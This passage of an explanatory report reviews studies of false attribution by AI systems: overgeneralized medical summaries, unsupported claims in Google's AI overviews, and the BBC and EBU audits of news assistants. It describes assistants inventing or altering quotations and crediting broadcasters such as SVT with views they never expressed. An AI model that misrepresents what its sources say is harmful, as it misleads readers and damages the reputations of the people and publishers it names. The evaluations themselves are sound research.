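
The summary puts the finding in the present tense. It also claims that healthy choices lower the risk, while the study reported only an association between them. Women with healthier habits might also differ in other ways that affect their risk.

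Another study found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the study's quoted conclusion.

All ten models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts, so their scores can be compared directly. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a perfectly faithful set of summaries would score 20% in this table.

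| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
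| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

LLaMA 3.3 70B had the worst result, which works out to 73 abstracts that it made broader. Only 80 could be made broader, because the other 20 were already broad.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to be worse, and they recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance. The models are also several generations old, so the ranking is of little use to anyone choosing a product today.

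The second column of figures shows a surprising result. Telling models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they present the idea as untested. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

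They also compared the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts write short summaries of new medical studies for other experts. The Journal Watch summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly more likely than the articles to draw broad conclusions. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the articles to draw broad conclusions, and their odds of doing so were 4.85 times those of the human summaries.

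Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, less than three times as many. The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo in one setting, which falls short of the study's corrected threshold for significance, to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model, although Claude had done best on the abstracts. Journal Watch is also a demanding standard, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office promoting a discovery might do worse.

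The number of false attributions among these broad conclusions is probably lower than the table suggests. One example is a DeepSeek summary stating that bariatric surgery "is associated with" fewer cancers, where the abstract had "was associated with". Many readers would accept that as a fair paraphrase. Summaries rarely turned a description into advice, which seems the change most likely to affect a patient's treatment. In the older models, for which the study gives a breakdown, between 0.5% and 5% of summaries did so. The most common change was from a limited claim to a generic one, and how serious that is depends on what the summary left out.

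A broad claim is sometimes true even when the study being summarized did not make it. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such claims, found that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by pointing to established knowledge and related findings. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a drug works but a poor way to report one study, because a summary that begins "the study concluded" then credits a single team with the conclusions of a whole field.

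### What newer models still get wrong

In 2020 a summarizer could rename Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". Current models rarely make such crude errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, describes a shift from fabrication to plausible statements that are hard to verify. By 2023 some researchers were arguing that models had largely solved summarization, and several studies found fewer hallucinations in the models' summaries than in human-written ones.

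In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested that view on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The models summarized Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, conference talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then rated the model summaries and a human one without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. The human summaries were more faithful and informative, while those by GPT and Claude read more smoothly.

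Liu and colleagues measured factual accuracy with four automatic methods that check a summary's individual claims. Their main test accepted evidence from the source or the web, and human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version of the test, which accepted evidence only from the source, is more relevant to attribution. On four of the five collections, human summaries scored 0.80 to 0.85 in this version, and the models' summaries scored 0.72 to 0.80.

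On the scientific papers the order reversed, with people scoring 0.69 and the models 0.72 to 0.75. The human summaries of these papers were news articles for general readers, and their writers had added accurate background that wasn't in the papers. The human score recovered when the test allowed evidence from the web. Adding such background is misattribution only if the writer credits it to the researchers.

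The human summaries also lost 15% to 31%, which suggests that the method counts legitimate additions and checking errors along with real mistakes, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of the claims were false attributions. GPT-5.4 did the checking in all four methods and was also one of the five contestants. In the source-only test, its summaries came first among the models on four of the five collections. They may have been the best, or the checker may have given higher scores to its own style. The human lead is more convincing because it also appears in the crowd workers' ratings.

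More detailed instructions helped somewhat, unlike the single warning in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. On a smaller sample of 120 texts, human summaries beat the models' summaries on faithfulness 74% of the time when the models received a one-sentence request, 68% when they received detailed guidance for each kind of text, and 64% when they also reviewed and corrected their drafts.

To examine the remaining errors, Liu and colleagues gave their own unpublished paper to each of the five models and asked for an abstract of 100 to 200 words that made no claims beyond the paper. The five abstracts contained eight errors, with at least one in each. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, but the paper reported that GPT had. Qwen gave a range of results for one of the checking methods, 0.08 to 0.13, that the paper did not report for that method. Kimi reported that GPT and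 Claude had the most similar writing styles, a comparison the paper did not make. Claude wrote that the study used eight measures of language, but it used seven.

One of the eight is debatable. Gemini wrote that letting models judge their own summaries mainly inflates their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as the reverse of their finding, which was that the effect is most visible in coherence and conciseness. But in their own table, letting models judge themselves narrowed the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, compared with 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on informativeness. Gemini's sentence misreports the paper's conclusion, but the data fit the part about faithfulness, though not the part about informativeness. Since a paper's findings can be read in more than one way, some of the disagreement among annotators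 elsewhere is probably unavoidable.

This was a single document, and the study included no conversations or clinical notes. It therefore cannot show whether the newest models still confuse speakers as Llama 3.3 did.

### From the laboratory to products in use

Most of the conversations in these tests had two speakers, but real consulting rooms can be more crowded. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, or that picked up a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy when a nurse came into the room. In the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the 141 British general practitioners who used such tools reported more errors when several patients or carers were present. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that the physician in an orthopaedic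 office gave low marks to 6 of 68 AI notes. In five of the six, the software had put stray background words or fragments of conversation into key parts of the note. Two-speaker tests therefore probably understate how often software credits the wrong person in a busy room.

These reports from practice don't establish the missing rate, however. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* evaluates an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations. That figure counts people rather than errors, so someone who saw one bad note in a hundred counts the same as someone who saw fifty. Only a fifth of those who had seen any hallucinations described them as frequent. Staff can also report only the errors they notice, and a well-written false sentence is easy to miss.

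A laboratory error rate also doesn't show how many errors reach a reader. Clinicians are supposed to correct a draft before it enters the record, and 41% of the British doctors said they corrected nearly all of their drafts. Nobody edits a notification or an AI overview before it appears. Companies can change the model behind a product at any time, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists.

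These tests differ from search mainly in that researchers give the model its source, while the system behind an AI overview also has to find pages and choose which to cite.

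## How often do AI search overviews say things their cited pages do not?

Google bases its case for the accuracy of its overviews on the links beside them. Several teams have tested this by checking claims in AI answers against the cited pages. In overviews for trending searches, 11% of claims were unsupported, compared with about half of the cited statements in overviews for medical questions. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality, but the teams also disagreed about what counts as a claim, as its source, and as support.

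### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues ran the largest audit of Google's overviews. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they used software to run 55,393 Google searches from one location in the United States, taken from Google's public list of trending queries. Just over half were about sports. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The researchers downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to extract 98,020 atomic claims from the overviews. The same model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

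| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim, stated directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The claim in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information about the claim | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A statement that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent. Including ambiguous claims in that figure is debatable. For example, one overview described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a director. A cited Netflix page gave the year as 2024 and the Hollywood Reporter gave it as 2023, so one of the sources did make the claim. Without ambiguous claims, the rate falls to 9.6%.

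Counting vague claims as supported may instead make the failure rate too low. Another overview said that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m., but the cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues counted the claim as supported, but presenting the 2025 finishing time as the 2026 schedule looks more like an escalation. If every vague claim counted as a failure, the rate would rise to 15.4%.

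Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two, one labeled clear and one vague, should have received less favorable labels. The check is good evidence that the failures the model found are real, but weaker evidence about failures it missed. One error among the 20 clear verdicts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25% for that label, which covers most of the claims, though some of those errors might only move a claim from clear to vague. The extraction step also left out about one in six of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so those facts went unchecked.

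### Correct answers with unsupported claims

In April 2026 the New York Times published an analysis it had requested from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI test in which every question has a single short answer. GPT-5 compared each overview with the answer key, and HallOumi++, Oumi's model for detecting unsupported claims, compared the overview's claims with the cited text.

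When Google's Gemini 3 model generated the overviews, 91% gave the right answer. Oumi could check support for 1,609 overviews containing 4,876 claims, and the cited text supported 67% of those claims. Of the overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

The Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes errors that overviews made about named people. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Another stated that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

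Oumi had run the same questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 powered the hardest answers. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds, but the cited pages appeared to support the overviews less well. Evidence for that decline comes from the 158 questions for which Oumi could collect the overview and its citations both times.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
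| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 questions, not of correct answers, as the Times reported. Among correct answers, the figures are about 42% and 60%. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 158 questions are less than 4% of the test and may not be typical of it. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, more of them would contain an unsupported claim even if each claim was as reliable as before.

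Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said Oumi's study had "serious holes". The company gave a fuller statement to Ortiz (2026) in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, objecting that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and tested questions unlike those people type into Google.

Errors in the benchmark could explain some of the 9% of overviews that GPT-5 marked wrong. They don't affect the 67%, because the support check compares claims with cited pages and doesn't use the answer key. Webb also points out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version.

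Google's stronger objection is that the test questions don't resemble ordinary searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed. Google's corrected version reuses about a quarter of those questions, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how overviews perform on ordinary searches. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", although he considers outside tests essential.

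Oumi checked a small sample of the AI judge's verdicts by hand. On 25 correct overviews, it found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At three claims per overview, that is roughly 75 verdicts.

The Times also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, by applying Oumi's error rate to more than five trillion searches a year. But as Ortiz notes, not every search produces an overview. If 13.7% do, as Xu and colleagues measured, the same calculation gives about seven million wrong answers an hour. Even that estimate is right only if overviews are wrong as often for ordinary searches as for questions chosen for their difficulty. Google itself has published a higher error rate, 28%, for Gemini 3, but said that overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

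The difference between accuracy and support was even clearer in a medical audit. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. They collected the results in September 2026 and found overviews for 96.4% of the questions. Of the 12,175 cited statements that the public version of HallOumi could score, it rated 47.1% as supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

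A further 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. Some overviews cited nothing, more often for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. An overview's accuracy and completeness had almost no relationship with how well its cited pages supported it (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may write partly from its training or that Google's system may add the links afterwards, but they cannot determine from their audit which happened.

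### What counts as support

One audit had three judges grade the same claims, so it shows how much the results depend on the judge. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 medical, economic and general questions and asked for claims backed by YouTube videos. They kept the 11,943 claims that had at least 60 characters and cited a single video. The judges received each claim with the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

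| Judge | Unsupported claims, by subject | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% | Specific details missing from the source |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% | Specific details missing from the source |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% | Overstatement |

The added details, such as exact dates or names that the video never gives, are insertions, and the overstatements are escalations. GPT-5.2 marked about 11% of the claims on general questions as overstated, while neither of the other judges marked much more than 1% in any subject. An audit's estimate of how often AI search exaggerates may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the search system. All three judges classified a minority of the failures as outright contradictions.

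The human annotators did not settle whether GPT-5.2 or Grok was right. In a sample of 102 claims, one annotator accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged, but considered 14 unsupported that Grok had missed. In a separate sample of 101, a second annotator considered 46 claims unsupported, of which GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok missed seven. A closely related Grok model judged the claims in the audit of trending searches. Its instructions were different, but it may also have been lenient, so the 11% figure may leave out many exaggerations that GPT-5.2 would have flagged.

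HallOumi errs in the other direction. Agnoli and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 statements and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of them, HallOumi marked the statement as unsupported but people thought the page supported it. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Their result also casts some doubt on Oumi's much cleaner check, although Oumi used a newer version of the model.

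### What counts as a claim and as its source

The audits also divided up the answers differently and gave their judges different amounts of text.

| Audit | Unit | Text given to the judge | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Atomic claim | Every page the overview cites | 11.0% |
| Webb | Claim, roughly a sentence | Short fragments of the cited pages | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statement | Pages cited for that statement | 52.9% (43.3% corrected) |
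| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Claim with one cited video | The video's transcript and description | 3.7% to 18.7% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citation | The cited page | 30.6% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Relevant statement | Every page the system lists | 12.5% to 97.5% |

The more facts a checked passage contains, the more likely it is that at least one is unsupported. According to Webb, Oumi checked overviews sentence by sentence, while Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts. Suppose that 11% of single facts are unsupported and that these are randomly distributed. A sentence with three facts would then contain at least one unsupported fact 30% of the time, and a sentence with four would do so 37% of the time. The difference in passage length could therefore explain much of the gap between 11% and 33%, even if the overviews were equally reliable. The medical statements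 were longer still, averaging about 40 words.

Oumi also gave its judge less text than Xu and colleagues did. Many links in overviews lead to a passage that the browser highlights, and Oumi supplied only those passages. A claim whose support is two paragraphs further down fails Oumi's test but passes Xu and colleagues'. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the passages. Since the source is normally the whole page, Oumi's method probably overstates how often Google credits a page with something it doesn't contain, though it may better reflect what a hurried reader will find after clicking.

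Xu and colleagues leniently counted a claim as supported if any page the overview cited backed it, even when the claim's own link led to a different page. The typical overview cited eight pages.

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research assistants. They measured how many relevant statements had no support on any listed page, and how many citations pointed to a page that did not support the statement. In GPT-5's deep research mode, which writes long reports, only 12.5% of relevant statements had no support, but about a fifth of citations pointed to the wrong page. In GPT-5's ordinary search mode, the figures were 58.9% and more than two thirds.

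The study's judge, also GPT-5, agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62), and at least one of the results should be read with caution. Perplexity's research mode had an unsupported rate of 97.5%, but 58% of its citations were accurate. By the study's averages, that is about three or four accurate citations per answer, but only one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

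Seo and colleagues judged each citation separately, using questions from 28 expert communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The share of citations that misreported their source ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst of the ten models. Claude Haiku took nearly a third of its citations from blogs and social media, while GPT-5 favored official sources but misreported them 42.3% of the time.

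The researchers accessed these models through developer interfaces, which may not behave like the public products. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers, compared the two. Google's developer model cited 457 English-language websites and its AI Overviews cited 468, with a similar concentration on the most popular ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cited only 21, while ChatGPT cited 641.

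### Pages that nobody could read

A missing page can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how researchers handle it. Xu and colleagues did not download social media pages, including Facebook posts and YouTube videos, but they kept the claims from overviews that cited those pages. About 60% of the claims they labeled incorrect or omitted came from such overviews. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the overall rate would be 5.3% instead of 11.0%. That assumption is very generous, especially for claims that a readable page contradicted.

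Pages that change quickly caused a similar problem. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mostly because people had searched for the weather. By the time the software downloaded a forecast, sometimes days after the overview appeared, the temperatures on the page no longer matched those in the overview.

When some of a statement's cited pages were unavailable, Agnoli and colleagues kept the statement if a readable page supported it and excluded it otherwise. This biases the result in Google's favor. If all 2,618 excluded statements were unsupported, the support rate measured with HallOumi would fall from 47.1% to 38.8%. If all were supported, it would rise to 56.5%.

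A video's transcript can miss what appears on screen. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for about 1,000 claims, half of which it had previously classified as unsupported. It then classified about 125 more claims as supported, or roughly a quarter of the earlier failures.

Question difficulty is harder to assess. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were more complex than those in the other audits, but within their own sample HallOumi's support rate fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The subject alone doesn't explain the gap either, since health had the highest support rate of any topic in the trending searches, at 94.8%, though that figure comes from just 74 overviews. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy,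 but measured consistency and medical safeguards instead of support for each claim.

A claim that appears on none of the cited pages may still have a source. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, partly through conversations donated by users. Some claims in the answers matched pages that the system had found but not cited. Such a claim is a misassignment, but an auditor who sees only the cited pages will have trouble telling it from an insertion.

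### From one claim to a whole overview

A reader sees a whole overview, so the chance that it contains at least one unsupported claim matters more than the rate per claim. If each of *n* claims is unsupported with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, that chance is:

P(at least one unsupported claim) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Oumi's data has 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews, or about three per overview. If *p*, the share of claims that fail, is 33% and claims fail independently, about 70% of overviews would contain at least one failed claim (1 − 0.67³). Xu and colleagues had about 13 claims per overview, and 11% of them failed, so the same formula gives 78%.

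| Audit | Claims per overview | Expected share with an unsupported claim | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 3 | 70% | 52% to 61% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 78% | 58% |

Oumi's observed share is a range because Webb doesn't say how many of the wrong overviews had unsupported claims. The lower figure is the share if none of them did, and the upper figure is the share if all of them did.

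The two audits found very different rates of claims that the judge could not find in the cited text. But the share of overviews with at least one such claim was nearly the same in both, at more than half. Even when the rate per claim is low, an overview that makes many claims can still be likely to contain one that the cited text doesn't support.

Both observed shares are also lower than they would be if errors were independent. This means that the errors cluster in fewer overviews, with more errors in each faulty one. In the trending searches, faulty overviews averaged 2.5 unsupported claims, compared with about 1.8 if errors were independent. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did. If errors were independent, an overview with 13 claims would almost never have so few supported.

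Some of this clustering comes from how the errors were measured. An outdated weather page can make every number in an overview count as unsupported, and a missing Facebook post can do the same to several claims. Overviews also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to contain no errors. But real mistakes can cluster too, for example when the system answers the wrong question or relies on an irrelevant page. Someone who finds one unsupported claim in an overview therefore has good reason to check the rest.

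Seo and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. For Claude Sonnet, 13.1% of citations misreported their source, and 62.9% of answers had at least one such citation. With an average of 12.7 citations per answer, about 83% of answers would have one if the errors were independent. Part of the difference may come from citations the researchers couldn't check, since they retrieved only 58.3% of the cited addresses. They also report that up to 96% of answers had at least one misleading citation, but that figure includes accurate citations of unsuitable sources, such as a personal blog for a medical question, so it is not a rate of false attribution.

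### Claims about people and organizations

None of these audits gives a separate error rate for claims about people or organizations. Xu and colleagues found that the share of supported claims ranged from 85.9% to 94.8% across topics, after excluding searches for live information and the climate category. More than half of the overviews were about sports or entertainment, and many of those presumably concerned named people, but the total gives a wrong kick-off time the same weight as a false criminal accusation.

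The closest thing to a breakdown is in the video audit. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several measured features at once:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance that a judge finds a claim unsupported, each *x* is a feature of the claim, and each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with failure. The model was fitted separately for each judge and subject. One feature was the share of a claim's noun phrases that appeared word for word in the video's transcript, title or description. Its β ranged from −1.65 to −3.07, so with the other features held equal, the odds of failure were 81% to 95% lower for a claim whose noun phrases all appeared there than for a claim with none that did. Claims closer in meaning to the transcript also failed less often, while longer claims failed more.

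Claims also failed less often on economic and general questions when a larger share of their names appeared in the source. The researchers could not detect this effect on medical questions, perhaps because 79.2% of those claims contained no names. The measure combines people with organizations and places, and a name missing from the source is often itself the unsupported detail, so the result doesn't show that claims about people are riskier.

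The audits would also miss some of the most damaging errors about people. Xu and colleagues told their judge to mark a claim incorrect if it swapped values between two parties, so it could catch an overview that gave one team's score to another. But like other claim-by-claim checks, theirs could easily pass an overview that attributes the cracked bridge to the Ferrow dentist instead of his namesake.

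Trending searches are a poor place to look for such cases because they tend to involve people whom many others are already writing about. A small-town dentist rarely trends, and there are fewer pages about him that could correct a mistake. Overviews also change often. When Xu and colleagues saw an overview for the same query on two different dates, the text was identical only 0.06% of the time. A false statement about someone may therefore be gone before that person searches for it, so failing to find one doesn't show that nobody else saw it.

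## How do AI assistants handle quotations and news sources?

The audits of AI overviews mostly used language models as judges, and they counted claims rather than quotations. Journalists have checked AI assistants' answers by hand to see whether the people quoted said those words and whether the named publisher made the claim.

### What the broadcasters tested

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, telling them to use BBC News where possible. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that BBC journalists who knew the subjects found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten. For example, Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping, but the service does recommend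 vaping to smokers who want to quit.

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same four assistants 30 shared questions in 14 languages during May and June 2025. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some broadcasters added their own about local news. The 271 journalists who marked the answers did not know which assistant had written them. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

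Altogether they marked 3,062 answers. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

### Altered and invented quotations

The BBC's first study found eight quotations attributed to BBC articles that had been altered or did not appear in the article. The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* (2025) gives this as 13% of the quotations, but by Tobitt's account the BBC divided the eight quotations by the 62 answers that quoted it. If some answers contained several quotations, fewer than 13% of the quotations were false. The sample is also so small that even the rate per answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

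The second study had a much larger sample, with 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. In 12% of these, the journalists found a significant problem with the quoted words or their attribution. The EBU's raw counts also include answers with smaller problems.

| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant problem | Smaller problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% |
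| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% |

When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer contained three false quotations. One altered a real statement by Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union. She had complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" and no "compensation". The meaning is roughly the same, as if the model had paraphrased her inside the quotation marks. Perplexity attributed the other two quotations to the union and a city council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find either anywhere. Readers would have taken the council quotation as the council's official position.

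An assistant can also turn a fair news report into a false quotation. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Radio-Canada's journalist pointed out that Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and that several outlets had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT may have drawn on those reports and put the outlets' words "trade war" inside the quotation marks.

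The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the problems the journalists found into 38 types. They range from missing links to an overconfident tone, and one answer can have several. The types in this table involve false attribution.

| Type of error | Example | Form of false attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which the cited page did not contain | Insertion |
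| Altered quotation | ChatGPT had Trudeau say "stupid trade war" | Insertion of wording |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" | Misassignment |
| Wrong owner of an opinion | Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a London researcher's conclusion about climate change and forest fires | Misassignment |
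| Inaccurate scope | ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the number for the UK and Europe | Escalation |
| Faulty reasoning | Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to" the site he had not given one | Insertion |

The last example is unusual because Perplexity described its search results correctly and then turned the broadcaster's silence into a denial.

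### "According to" a broadcaster

Gemini accounts for much of the 31% overall rate of significant sourcing problems. It had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be 18%.

The 72% covers every Gemini answer that the journalists counted as a significant failure, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini credited a source with something false. An answer with no link to a specific page counted even if every word was true, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. In 54%, including some of those without links, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or that nobody could check. Typically it wrote something like "according to RTVE and other sources" and then linked to a different publisher or to nothing. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

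Some of these claims did misrepresent SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster. Asked whether Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that he had undermined democratic institutions. Gemini had attributed other people's opinions to SVT. SVT called this "deeply troubling", understandably, since its reputation depends on not taking sides.

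Gemini did better on facts, with significant factual errors, excluding quotations, in 14% of its answers, the lowest share of the four assistants. ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%. As in the medical audit of Google's overviews, factual accuracy was a poor indicator of sourcing quality.

The wording of the test may have led Gemini to make more false mentions of broadcasters than it would in ordinary use. Every prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied by mentioning the broadcaster's name without using its pages. But the assistants also had better access to the articles than usual, because many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from reading their sites and lifted these blocks for the test.

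### Broadcasters as judges

The broadcasters were judging how AI companies treated their own work, and they have a stake in the result. The EBU wants regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. But a broadcaster's own journalists are among the people best placed to notice that it never published something.

A judge's bias has little effect on checking a quotation, which either matches the page or doesn't. Bias matters more when judging whether an assistant added its own slant. The Dutch broadcaster NOS, for example, objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because readers might take "positive" as NOS's own view. The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of this range may be due to differences in language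 and to small samples, since each broadcaster marked only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but some broadcasters were probably also stricter than others. Project teams checked every significant issue that their journalists reported. This helped protect the assistants from unfair marks but was less likely to catch errors the journalists missed.

The choice of questions probably didn't disadvantage the assistants. The organizers started with common searches by real audiences and kept the questions that the largest number of broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. They also had to settle the list well before the test, which left out many breaking stories, a kind of news that assistants tend to handle badly.

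The only available measure of progress is the share of the BBC's own answers with significant issues, which fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The second round had fewer breaking stories, which would lower the rate even if the assistants had stayed the same. But it also used free versions of all four assistants, whereas the first used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, though ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

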